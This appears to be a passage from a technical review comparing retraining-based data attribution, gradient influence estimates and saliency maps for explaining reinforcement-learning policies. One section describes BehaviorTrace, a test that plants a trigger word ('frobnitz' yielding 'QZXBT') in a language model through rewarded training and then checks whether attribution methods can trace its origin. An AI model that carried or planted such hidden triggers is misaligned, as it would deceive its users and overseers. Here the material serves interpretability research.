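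These experiments come closer to testing explanations of a policy than the language-model results do, because the researchers removed the suspected demonstrations and the behaviour changed as expected. However, they did not check the estimated sizes of the effects, and they measured overall success rather than a single action. Someone also has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. In a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, while in the easier Lift task about 15 per cent of the data was enough for the best performance. *CUPID* acknowledges that choosing demonstrations one by one ignores how they interact, which matters more as the group grows.

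### When to use gradients and when to retrain

*CUPID* reports that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much compute as training the policy once. Removing each of 1,000 HalfCheetah trajectories in turn, with five seeds, takes 5,005 training runs. Gradients are therefore useful for narrowing down a long list of candidates, such as individual trajectories or many alternative groupings, and retraining can then test the few that matter.

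A sensible test would remove five groups, one at a time: the three with the highest scores, a random group of the same size, and one with a low score. With five seeds and the full data as a baseline, this takes 30 runs. The test includes a low-scoring group because the estimates can miss a group that supplies nearly all the experience in a state. If removing it also changes the action, the scores are not a safe guide to which groups to ignore. For ten fixed clusters, retraining without each one in turn takes 55 runs, including the baseline, so screening them first saves less than half of the computation and risks discarding the group that explains the action.

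It is uncertain how well gradient estimates would work for behaviour clusters. Li and colleagues compared estimates with retraining on language models, *CUPID* removed demonstrations chosen by their scores, and Deshmukh and colleagues retrained without clusters but did not compute gradient estimates. None of them compared gradient estimates with retraining on the same offline policy and the same behaviour clusters. The grid would be a good place to start because its policies are small enough to retrain with many seeds, and its distant walks would show whether an estimate accounts for how value passes from one cell to the next.

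## Removing data from a policy that collects its own

In *online* reinforcement learning, the learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy on that batch, and collects the next batch with the updated policy. Deleting a record from an early batch can therefore change all the later data. Anyone who explains an action by removing data has to decide whether to keep the later data as recorded or let the retrained learner collect new data.

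Suppose a learner chooses between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.2, and arm B always gives a reward of 1. The learner's estimate for each arm starts at 0 and then equals the average of the rewards it has learned from that arm. The learner tries A in round 1 and B in round 2. In rounds 3 to 10, it pulls the arm with the higher estimate, which is always B.

Suppose we delete the B reading from round 2, so that the learner pulls B but learns nothing from it. If we keep the later data, eight readings of B remain, and the learner still ends up preferring B. If we instead rerun the learner from round 3, its estimate for B is still 0, so it pulls A, receives another 0.2, and stays with A to the end. Deleting the reading therefore changes the final preference only when the learner collects new data.

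The reading matters in the rerun because it led the learner to collect the other eight. Deleting the identical B reading from round 6 changes nothing under either method. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* therefore attributes behaviour to a record at a particular moment in training, not to its content alone.

### Replay and rerun

Let $z_{1:T}$ be the log of all $T$ rounds. Training on it produces the learner $\theta(z_{1:T})$. Training on the same log, but giving the update from round $t$ a weight of zero, produces $\theta^{-t}(z_{1:T})$. Let $F$ be some measure of the final learner, such as the probability of an action. The *replay effect* of the record from round $t$ keeps the whole log:

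$$F\bigl(\theta(z_{1:T})\bigr)-F\bigl(\theta^{-t}(z_{1:T})\bigr).$$

The *rerun effect* keeps the log only up to round $t$:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[F(\theta(z_{1:t},Z))\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[F(\theta^{-t}(z_{1:t},Z^{-t}))\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is the later data that the original learner would collect and $Z^{-t}$ is what the altered learner would collect. Both are random, so the formula averages over them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls this second quantity a conditional intervention, and subtracts in the opposite order.

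If the later data don't depend on the learner, the rerun effect equals the average replay effect. This is the case in offline learning, so Deshmukh and colleagues did not have to choose between them. In online learning, the rerun effect of a small change in a record's weight is the average replay effect plus the effect of the change in which data the learner collects. The second part is zero if every possible continuation leads to the same final result.

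Suppose we delete a whole behaviour cluster, such as every recording of "filling oxygen" from the first thousand episodes, and let the submarine continue learning. It may surface again by chance and learn the behaviour from new recordings. The rerun then measures the effect of losing those particular recordings, and we learn little about whether the policy needs such experience at all. To test that, we would have to delete new recordings of the behaviour as they appear, which requires a rule for assigning new trajectories to the old clusters.

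### What a log can reveal about a rerun

If a simulator is available, one can rerun the learner from the round of the first deletion. Otherwise, the effect of rerunning has to be inferred from recorded data, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that replaying those data is not always enough. Its proof uses a family of two-round environments in which the second round returns 0 or 1 and the final learner stores that number. In the original run, each outcome has probability one half. Every environment in the family produces the same logs with the same probabilities, and every replay gives the same answer.

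The environments differ in how the second round responds to a changed learner. Removing the first update lowers the probability of a 1 to about 0.02 in one environment and raises it to about 0.98 in another. Replaying cannot distinguish the two environments, because the original learner never enters the altered state.

The rerun effect becomes identifiable under stricter conditions. The learner may affect later data only through the actions it chooses, and both its update rule and its action probabilities must be known. Every continuation that the altered learner could produce must also be possible for the original one. We can then average over the original learner's logs, giving each a weight of

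$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi^{-t}_s(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s\mid x_s)},$$

where $x_s$ is the situation in round $s$, $a_s$ is the recorded action, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi^{-t}_s$ are the policies of the original and altered learners. A log counts for more if the altered learner would have been more likely to take the recorded actions.

Games and physical simulators usually satisfy the condition about actions. A training program that privately tests the current policy and then sets harder levels would violate it, because the level would depend on the learner in a way the log does not record.

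The two-armed learner fails the condition about continuations. It never pulls A after round 1, so its log has no data on what would happen if it kept pulling A. Random exploration fixes this in principle. Suppose the learner picks the arm with the lower estimate 5 per cent of the time. Without the first B reading, it then has a 66 per cent chance of pulling A in all eight remaining rounds, and otherwise it discovers B. The rerun effect on preferring B is therefore 0.66. But the original learner would pull A in all eight rounds in only about one log in 26 billion, so the weighted average would be useless in practice.

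The result also applies to an average over many logs that share the same beginning, but a real training run usually produces only one log. For most online policies, rerunning the learner in a simulator is the only realistic way to measure the rerun effect.

### When replay and rerun point in opposite directions

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* also proves that the two effects can have opposite signs. The proof uses a learner that chooses between two arms and stores its probability of pulling arm 1. After a reward, the learner shifts the log-odds towards the arm it pulled. The size of the shift is the learning rate times the reward, divided by the probability of pulling that arm, so rare actions get larger updates.

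Suppose both arms always pay 1, and the first pull of arm 1 raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.5. The learning rate in the second round is 1.5. These are the final probabilities of arm 1:

| | First reading kept | First reading removed |
|---|---|---|
| If the second pull is arm 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| If the second pull is arm 0 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Average, with the original second pull | 0.500 | 0.518 |
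| Average, with a new second pull | 0.500 | 0.281 |

Removing the reading makes arm 1 slightly more likely in the replay, because the altered learner responds more strongly to the same second pull. It makes arm 1 much less likely in the rerun, where the altered learner pulls that arm only a quarter of the time.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* gives a different, informal explanation of the reversal, in which a learner gets no reward from a poor arm and therefore turns to the better one. This cannot be how the reversal arises in the proof, because a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged under the proof's update rule.

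The gap between a record's influence under replay and under rerun shrinks when learning is slow. If the action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, but the bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With 100 rounds left, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and a learning rate of 0.001, the bound is 250 times the largest possible influence under replay. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the theorem does little to rule out a large one in long training runs.

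### Scoring one batch at a time

*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the choice by looking at a single round. It studies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common online algorithm that makes several updates on each batch before collecting the next. The batch is fixed during those updates, so ordinary gradient methods apply. The paper uses TracIn to score each record in the batch by how far it pushed the policy towards an action or higher reward.

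This method does not measure influence through later data. In the two-armed example, it could detect that the first B reading raised the estimate for B, but not that this led the learner to collect eight more readings. *A Snapshot of Influence* acknowledges that its scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because of this feedback between the policy and its data.

Experiments that remove data within a single round support the scores. The researchers deleted the records with negative scores for reward, went back to the policy from the start of the round, and trained it on the rest. This consistently improved the test reward in several environments and at different stages of training. When they filtered every batch this way, often removing only some of the negative records, the policies matched standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Deleting a similar share of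 records at random made training worse, so the improvement didn't come from having less data.

The method also shows how the records behind an action change during training. In a driving simulation, the researchers tracked the decision to slow down when close behind another car. Early on, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action worse, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, they came from similar situations. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and were mostly noise. Applying the method only to the last batch may therefore give no clear explanation for a behaviour that the policy learned much earlier.

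### Following a record's influence into later batches

*RL-IF* (October 2026) extends the gradient estimate across several rounds of PPO. Removing a record shifts the network's weights slightly. The method follows this shift through every later update, using

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift before the update, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The first term accounts for how later updates shrink or enlarge the shift, an effect TracIn leaves out. In the second term, $\Delta_0$ is the shift when the policy collected the batch. The matrix $B$ combines each record's gradient with the change in how likely the policy was to produce that record, so it estimates how collecting different data would change the update.

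The full method uses both terms and approximates a rerun, while the partial method drops the second term and approximates a replay. The researchers tested both methods on FrozenLake, a small grid of ice with holes, by removing individual records and letting the altered policy collect new data. They used 256 retraining runs over a horizon of two rounds. For the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, they drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each one. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and measured effects, with standard errors for FrozenLake.

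| Method | FrozenLake | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Partial | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full | 0.687 ± 0.041 | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The full method did best on FrozenLake, but the evidence that accounting for new data helped is weak. Its lead over the partial method is 0.226, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. Its lead over TracIn is less than one standard error. Since the methods share seeds, comparing them seed by seed would be more precise. On the two robots, the second term made almost no difference, and all the correlations were low.

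*RL-IF* relates this contrast to the training conditions. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times higher than on the robots, and the loss was much less curved, so a shift in the weights could change the collected data more. A two-round test also leaves little time for the data to diverge. A theorem in the paper limits how much the second term matters over longer periods, but it assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. The published settings list one learning rate for each task and no such decline.

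Like other gradient estimates, both versions would fail to predict the two-armed learner's switch to A. Shrinking the first update for B by a tenth leaves an estimate of 0.9, and the learner still chooses B every time. It switches to A only when the estimate falls below 0.2.

Looking further ahead can still change which records seem useful. In a lunar-landing game, *RL-IF* found records that appeared harmful over one round but helped over several. The researchers used the partial method to filter the data in windows of up to five rounds, retraining the policy on the old batches with the harmful records removed. On average, they needed 42.8 per cent fewer batches to match standard training. This result shows that the scores are useful for selecting data, but not that they predict the outcome of a rerun.

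### A planted behaviour with a known origin

Nautiyal tested whether gradient methods can find the records that taught a language model a particular behaviour. His test suite, BehaviorTrace (October 2026), plants the behaviour so that its origin is known. He first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote groups of four responses and learned to favour those with higher rewards. During the first 200 steps, half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the responses that received this bonus.

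In an earlier, similar set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without the responses that had a bonus, which reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Leaving out equally many random responses changed nothing on any seed. The smallest reduction is only three of the 20 test prompts, but the random control makes the overall result convincing. Nautiyal doesn't say whether the model generated new responses after the removal, so the test could have measured either a replay or a rerun effect.

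The gradient methods picked out responses with a bonus at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, worked about as well and matched or beat the best method on two of the three seeds. The algorithm learns only from groups whose responses receive different rewards, and the bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the steps in which the model was learning, whether or not it was learning the behaviour. A comparison method that looked only at a recent batch, as in *A Snapshot of Influence*, found none of the responses with a bonus because they all came from early in training.

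To compare individual responses, Nautiyal generated new ones from a saved model and measured how often a method ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. In one set of responses, fluency, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of a response, scored 0.724, and the gradient methods scored between 0.652 and 0.721. By this stage, 82 to 93 per cent of responses contained "QZXBT", so the model gave a lower probability to a response without it.

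After he corrected for fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Results varied even for one trained model. With a new set of responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer clearly better than guessing. Because the responses were new, the test measured whether gradients can be used to recognise the behaviour, which should be easier than finding the original responses that taught it. The experiment included only one gradient-direction method with the fluency correction, so TRAK and TracIn might do better or worse.

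One signal did appear on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone and compared it with a target gradient from the same tokens in real responses. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When he built the target by placing "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. The gradient of a whole response hides this signal because the trigger makes up only a few of its words.

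The result suggests scoring short passages instead of whole responses, but it doesn't yet identify which response taught the behaviour. Both gradients come from producing the same unusual word, so we should expect some similarity. Behaviours such as flattery have no single word to look for and may be spread over a whole response, and he leaves open whether the signal would still appear for them.

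## Comparison with saliency maps

A saliency map explains an action through the current input rather than the training data. On a game screen, it is usually a coloured overlay that is brightest over the most important pixels.

We can write a policy's score for an action as $f(x,\theta(D))$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta(D)$ are the weights learned from training data $D$. Retraining without part of the data shows how the score changes with $D$ for a fixed $x$, while a saliency map shows how it changes with $x$ for fixed weights.

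### Gradients and blurred patches

The quickest saliency map to compute is the gradient $\partial f_a/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the score of action $a$ changes when pixel $i$ becomes slightly brighter. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network. Like an influence function, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change. If the network already detects an enemy with certainty, making a pixel slightly brighter may not change the score, even though deleting the enemy would change the action.

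Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. They blur a small patch of the screen instead and measure how much the output changes. For a patch centred at $(i,j)$,

$$I'=I\odot(1-M_{ij})+A(I)\odot M_{ij},\qquad S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,\lVert z(I)-z(I')\rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the current frame, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy, and $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $z$ is the list of action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. On an 80×80 frame, testing every fifth pixel in each direction requires 256 blurred copies.

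In Pong, this method showed a strong agent attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the ball's predictable movement. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent also has a memory of earlier ones. The low score for the ball shows that the latest view of it adds little, which would also be true if the agent had been tracking the ball.

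Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, a paper that Deshmukh co-wrote, object that such maps also highlight features that have little to do with the chosen action. In one chess position, removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, although the queen plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen one. They therefore convert the value estimates $Q$ into relative scores and measure the fall for the chosen action $\hat a$:

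$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a),$$

where $s'$ is the state with the feature removed or blurred. They also compare the relative scores of the other actions before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero if those scores stay the same. The final saliency is

$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}.$$

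Suppose the Seaquest submarine has three actions, scored 2 for left, 1 for right and 1 for fire, and we use these scores in both methods.

| Blurred region | New scores (left, right, fire) | Greydanus and colleagues | Puri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy on the left | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Oxygen gauge | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 0.46 |

Blurring the oxygen gauge lowers all three scores equally, so the action probabilities don't change. The first method still ranks the gauge above the enemy on the left, while the second correctly gives it zero saliency.

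If the submarine couldn't see the enemy on the right, it would turn right, so this enemy is a reason for moving left. But the factor $K$ lowers its saliency from 0.50 to 0.46, because blurring the enemy changes the balance between the other actions. The second formula also depends on the scale of the rewards. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the policy chooses the same actions, but the saliency of the enemy on the left rises from 0.39 to 0.80.

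### Masking a robot's camera image

Recent work applies perturbation to *vision-language-action* policies, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur many random combinations of image regions. The score of region $i$ is the average squared change in the robot's action over the combinations that include it:

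$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{ki})\,\lVert\pi(V_k)-\pi(V)\rVert^2.$$

Here $V$ is the original image, $V_k$ is the $k$-th of $N$ masked copies, $m_{ki}$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible in copy $k$ and 0 if not, and $p$ is the probability that a region stays visible. They then calculate the share of the most important regions that lie in irrelevant background, such as a wall or a reflection. They report that this share predicts how well a policy performs under new conditions.

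As printed, the procedure gives irrelevant regions a positive score. Suppose an image has ten regions, the action changes by 1 when we hide the first, and the other nine are background that the policy ignores. With $p=0.5$, the first region scores 1. Each of the others scores 0.5, because half of the copies that hide it also hide the first. The smallest set of regions that makes up at least half of the total score contains five regions, four of them background, so the background share is 80 per cent even though the policy ignores the background. Subtracting from each region's score the average change over the copies in which that region stays visible would bring the nine background scores to zero. The share may still help to compare policies, but we can't treat it as the percentage of a decision that depends on the background.

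### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change if we destroy what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

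In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which forces it to memorise the images instead of learning what distinguishes the classes. Some methods still highlighted the object in the image, so their maps looked sensible even though the network had learned no real connection between the object and its label.

Whether a method passes depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on tasks built to have several objects in each picture, and guided backpropagation passed. For policies, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 evaluation that applied the weight test to five perturbation methods. On game screens, blurring a patch of uniform colour changes nothing, so open water in Seaquest gets a score of zero from any network, trained or random. Maps from a trained network and a random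 one can therefore look alike merely because both outline the objects on the screen.

### Changing the game

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a policy's output is sensitive to, but people usually want to know what the policy has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

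They tested three such claims by moving objects in modified versions of Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall, called a tunnel, is often highly salient. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should remain salient when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right.

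The original map may still have been accurate for its own frame, but the experiment counts against the conclusion that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. Deshmukh and colleagues rely on a similar conclusion when they support their Breakout attributions by noting that corner shots are part of the tunnelling strategy Greydanus and colleagues found. Watching the game can confirm that an agent makes tunnels, but a salient tunnel or a cluster labelled "right corner shot" doesn't show that the agent aims at them.

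In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was about as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes hurt the agent's performance, by different amounts, so the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score. But the score stayed about equally salient throughout, so the map did not show which changes would do the most harm. They also tested the third claim, that agents watch enemies more closely as the enemies approach, and found that moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

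Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Newer work on policies follows the same principle. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trains three policies in the survival game Crafter with different rewards, such as a bonus for diamonds or a penalty for attacking monsters. It treats state editing, which changes the situation and reruns the policy, as faithful by construction, but treats scores for input features only as useful, possibly noisy evidence. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that explanations of robot policies should also cover the later consequences of changing an input. Hiding a cup from a robot for a moment may barely change its next movement, but hiding it throughout the task could make the robot miss the cup.

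### Inputs with a known role

Another way to test a saliency map is to give the agent a known cue. Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred action, and trained agents to predict that action. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Both kinds of agent played at or above the human baseline and looked alike in play, but their saliency maps clearly differed. The test shows that blurring can detect a strong and compact cue. It is less informative about decisions that depend on several objects at once.

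*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) takes the idea of a known answer further by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. The rebuilt console reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games exactly, and every step from joystick to pixel is known. A saliency method that fails to find the joystick's effect there would be hard to trust elsewhere. But a policy that plays on the console is still a trained network, with no known mechanism to check a saliency map against.

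### Erasing pixels and retraining

If a saliency map ranks pixels correctly, erasing the top-ranked ones should reduce the network's accuracy more than erasing others. But networks also fail on images unlike their training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A classifier trained from the start on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

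The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test erases the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, then trains five new networks for each setting. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Gradients and two other basic methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image did much better.

ROAR applies the retraining idea to inputs, and it has the same problem with overlap as clusters do. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, erasing one leaves accuracy unchanged. Hooker and colleagues deal with this by erasing increasing fractions of the image and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. The result also describes the retrained network, which may use pixels that the original ignored.

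The shape of the erased area also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs without consulting any model. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring a saliency map makes its top-ranked pixels more compact and cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Tests that erase pixels without retraining depend on similar choices, such as the size of the erased patches and the values that replace them, both listed in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans.

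These experiments all used image classifiers. For Seaquest, one could erase the most salient pixels from every recorded frame and retrain the policy. If the retrained policy still moved the submarine left, it might have learned to react to the enemies' shots instead of the enemies. That would show what a policy can learn without seeing enemies, but not what the original policy used.

### The submarine's move to the left

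Deshmukh and colleagues attributed this move to recordings that they interpret as showing the submarine lining up to face enemies. A saliency map of the same screen might highlight an enemy near the left edge. The two explanations are compatible, because the trained network could be reacting to the enemy and could have learned that reaction from the recordings.

Saliency maps and data scores can be used together, as with *CUPID*'s book-pulling robot, which had partly learned to rely on the white background. A saliency map could highlight that background, and changing the scene could then confirm the problem. The data scores pointed to the demonstrations that paired the background with horizontal pulls, which made them candidates for removal.

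Each method can also detect an influence that the other misses. If the submarine moves left whatever is on the screen, no region is salient, but removing recordings full of leftward moves may change the action. If the policy can learn to face enemies from any of several clusters, removing any one of them doesn't change the action, although the enemy is still salient.

Combining the methods gives a more specific answer. One can blur the enemy for both the original and the retrained policies and compare the shares of training runs that move left. Suppose these are the results:

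| Training data | Enemy visible | Enemy blurred |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 90% | 30% |
| Without the "facing enemies" cluster | 40% | 35% |

Seeing the enemy raises the share of leftward moves by 60 percentage points when the policy is trained on all the data, but by only five when the cluster is left out. This would be good evidence that the cluster's recordings taught the policy to respond to the enemy. If the second row were 60 and 0 per cent, the response to the enemy would be as strong as before, and the cluster would have made leftward moves more common in general. The test needs no extra training, since the retrained policies already exist.

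Saliency maps from different stages of training can show when the response developed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such maps to track how agents' attention changes as they learn. The maps could show that the submarine began to react to enemies halfway through training, but not which recordings caused the change.

### The three methods side by side

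The costs in this table assume ten clusters and five seeds for retraining, and the blur method on an 80×80 screen.

| | Removing data and retraining | Gradient-based data estimates | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The training data, by a whole cluster | The weight of training examples, by a tiny amount | The current input |
| What stays fixed | The state and the training procedure | The state and the trained network around which the estimate applies | The trained weights |
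| What the method names | A cluster of recordings | Single steps, trajectories or groups, each with a score | Regions of the input |
| Cost per state | 55 actions to compute, after 55 training runs that serve every state | A gradient for the action, usually a curvature calculation, and a comparison with each example | One backward pass for gradients, or 257 forward passes for blurring |
| Main source of error | Training randomness and overlap between clusters | Large removals, and learned values that shift with the data | Unrealistic inputs, and conclusions that go beyond the map |
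| Access needed | All the training data and the training code | The weights and the training data, sometimes with saved checkpoints | The weights for gradients, or only the action scores for blurring |

Once the retraining is done, explaining another state takes less computation than making a blur map. For a single decision, though, a saliency map takes far less computation than retraining, and it is the only one of the three methods that can be used without the training data.

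Deshmukh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no other work to compare their method with, and described it as complementary to saliency maps. Puri and colleagues compare their saliency maps only with other saliency maps, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* compares tools that work on inputs or episodes, not on training data. It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct comparison of retraining and saliency maps on the same policy.

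A fair comparison would need a decision with a known cause in both the input and the data. Researchers could add a small green marker to the screen in 500 Seaquest recordings, always just before a move to the left, and train a policy that learns to turn left when the marker appears. A saliency map should then highlight the marker, and a policy retrained without those 500 recordings should stop responding to it. To test the whole trajectory method, the researchers would also have to let the clustering algorithm group the recordings. If it scattered the marked ones over all eight clusters, the method would not identify a cause that the saliency map could show.
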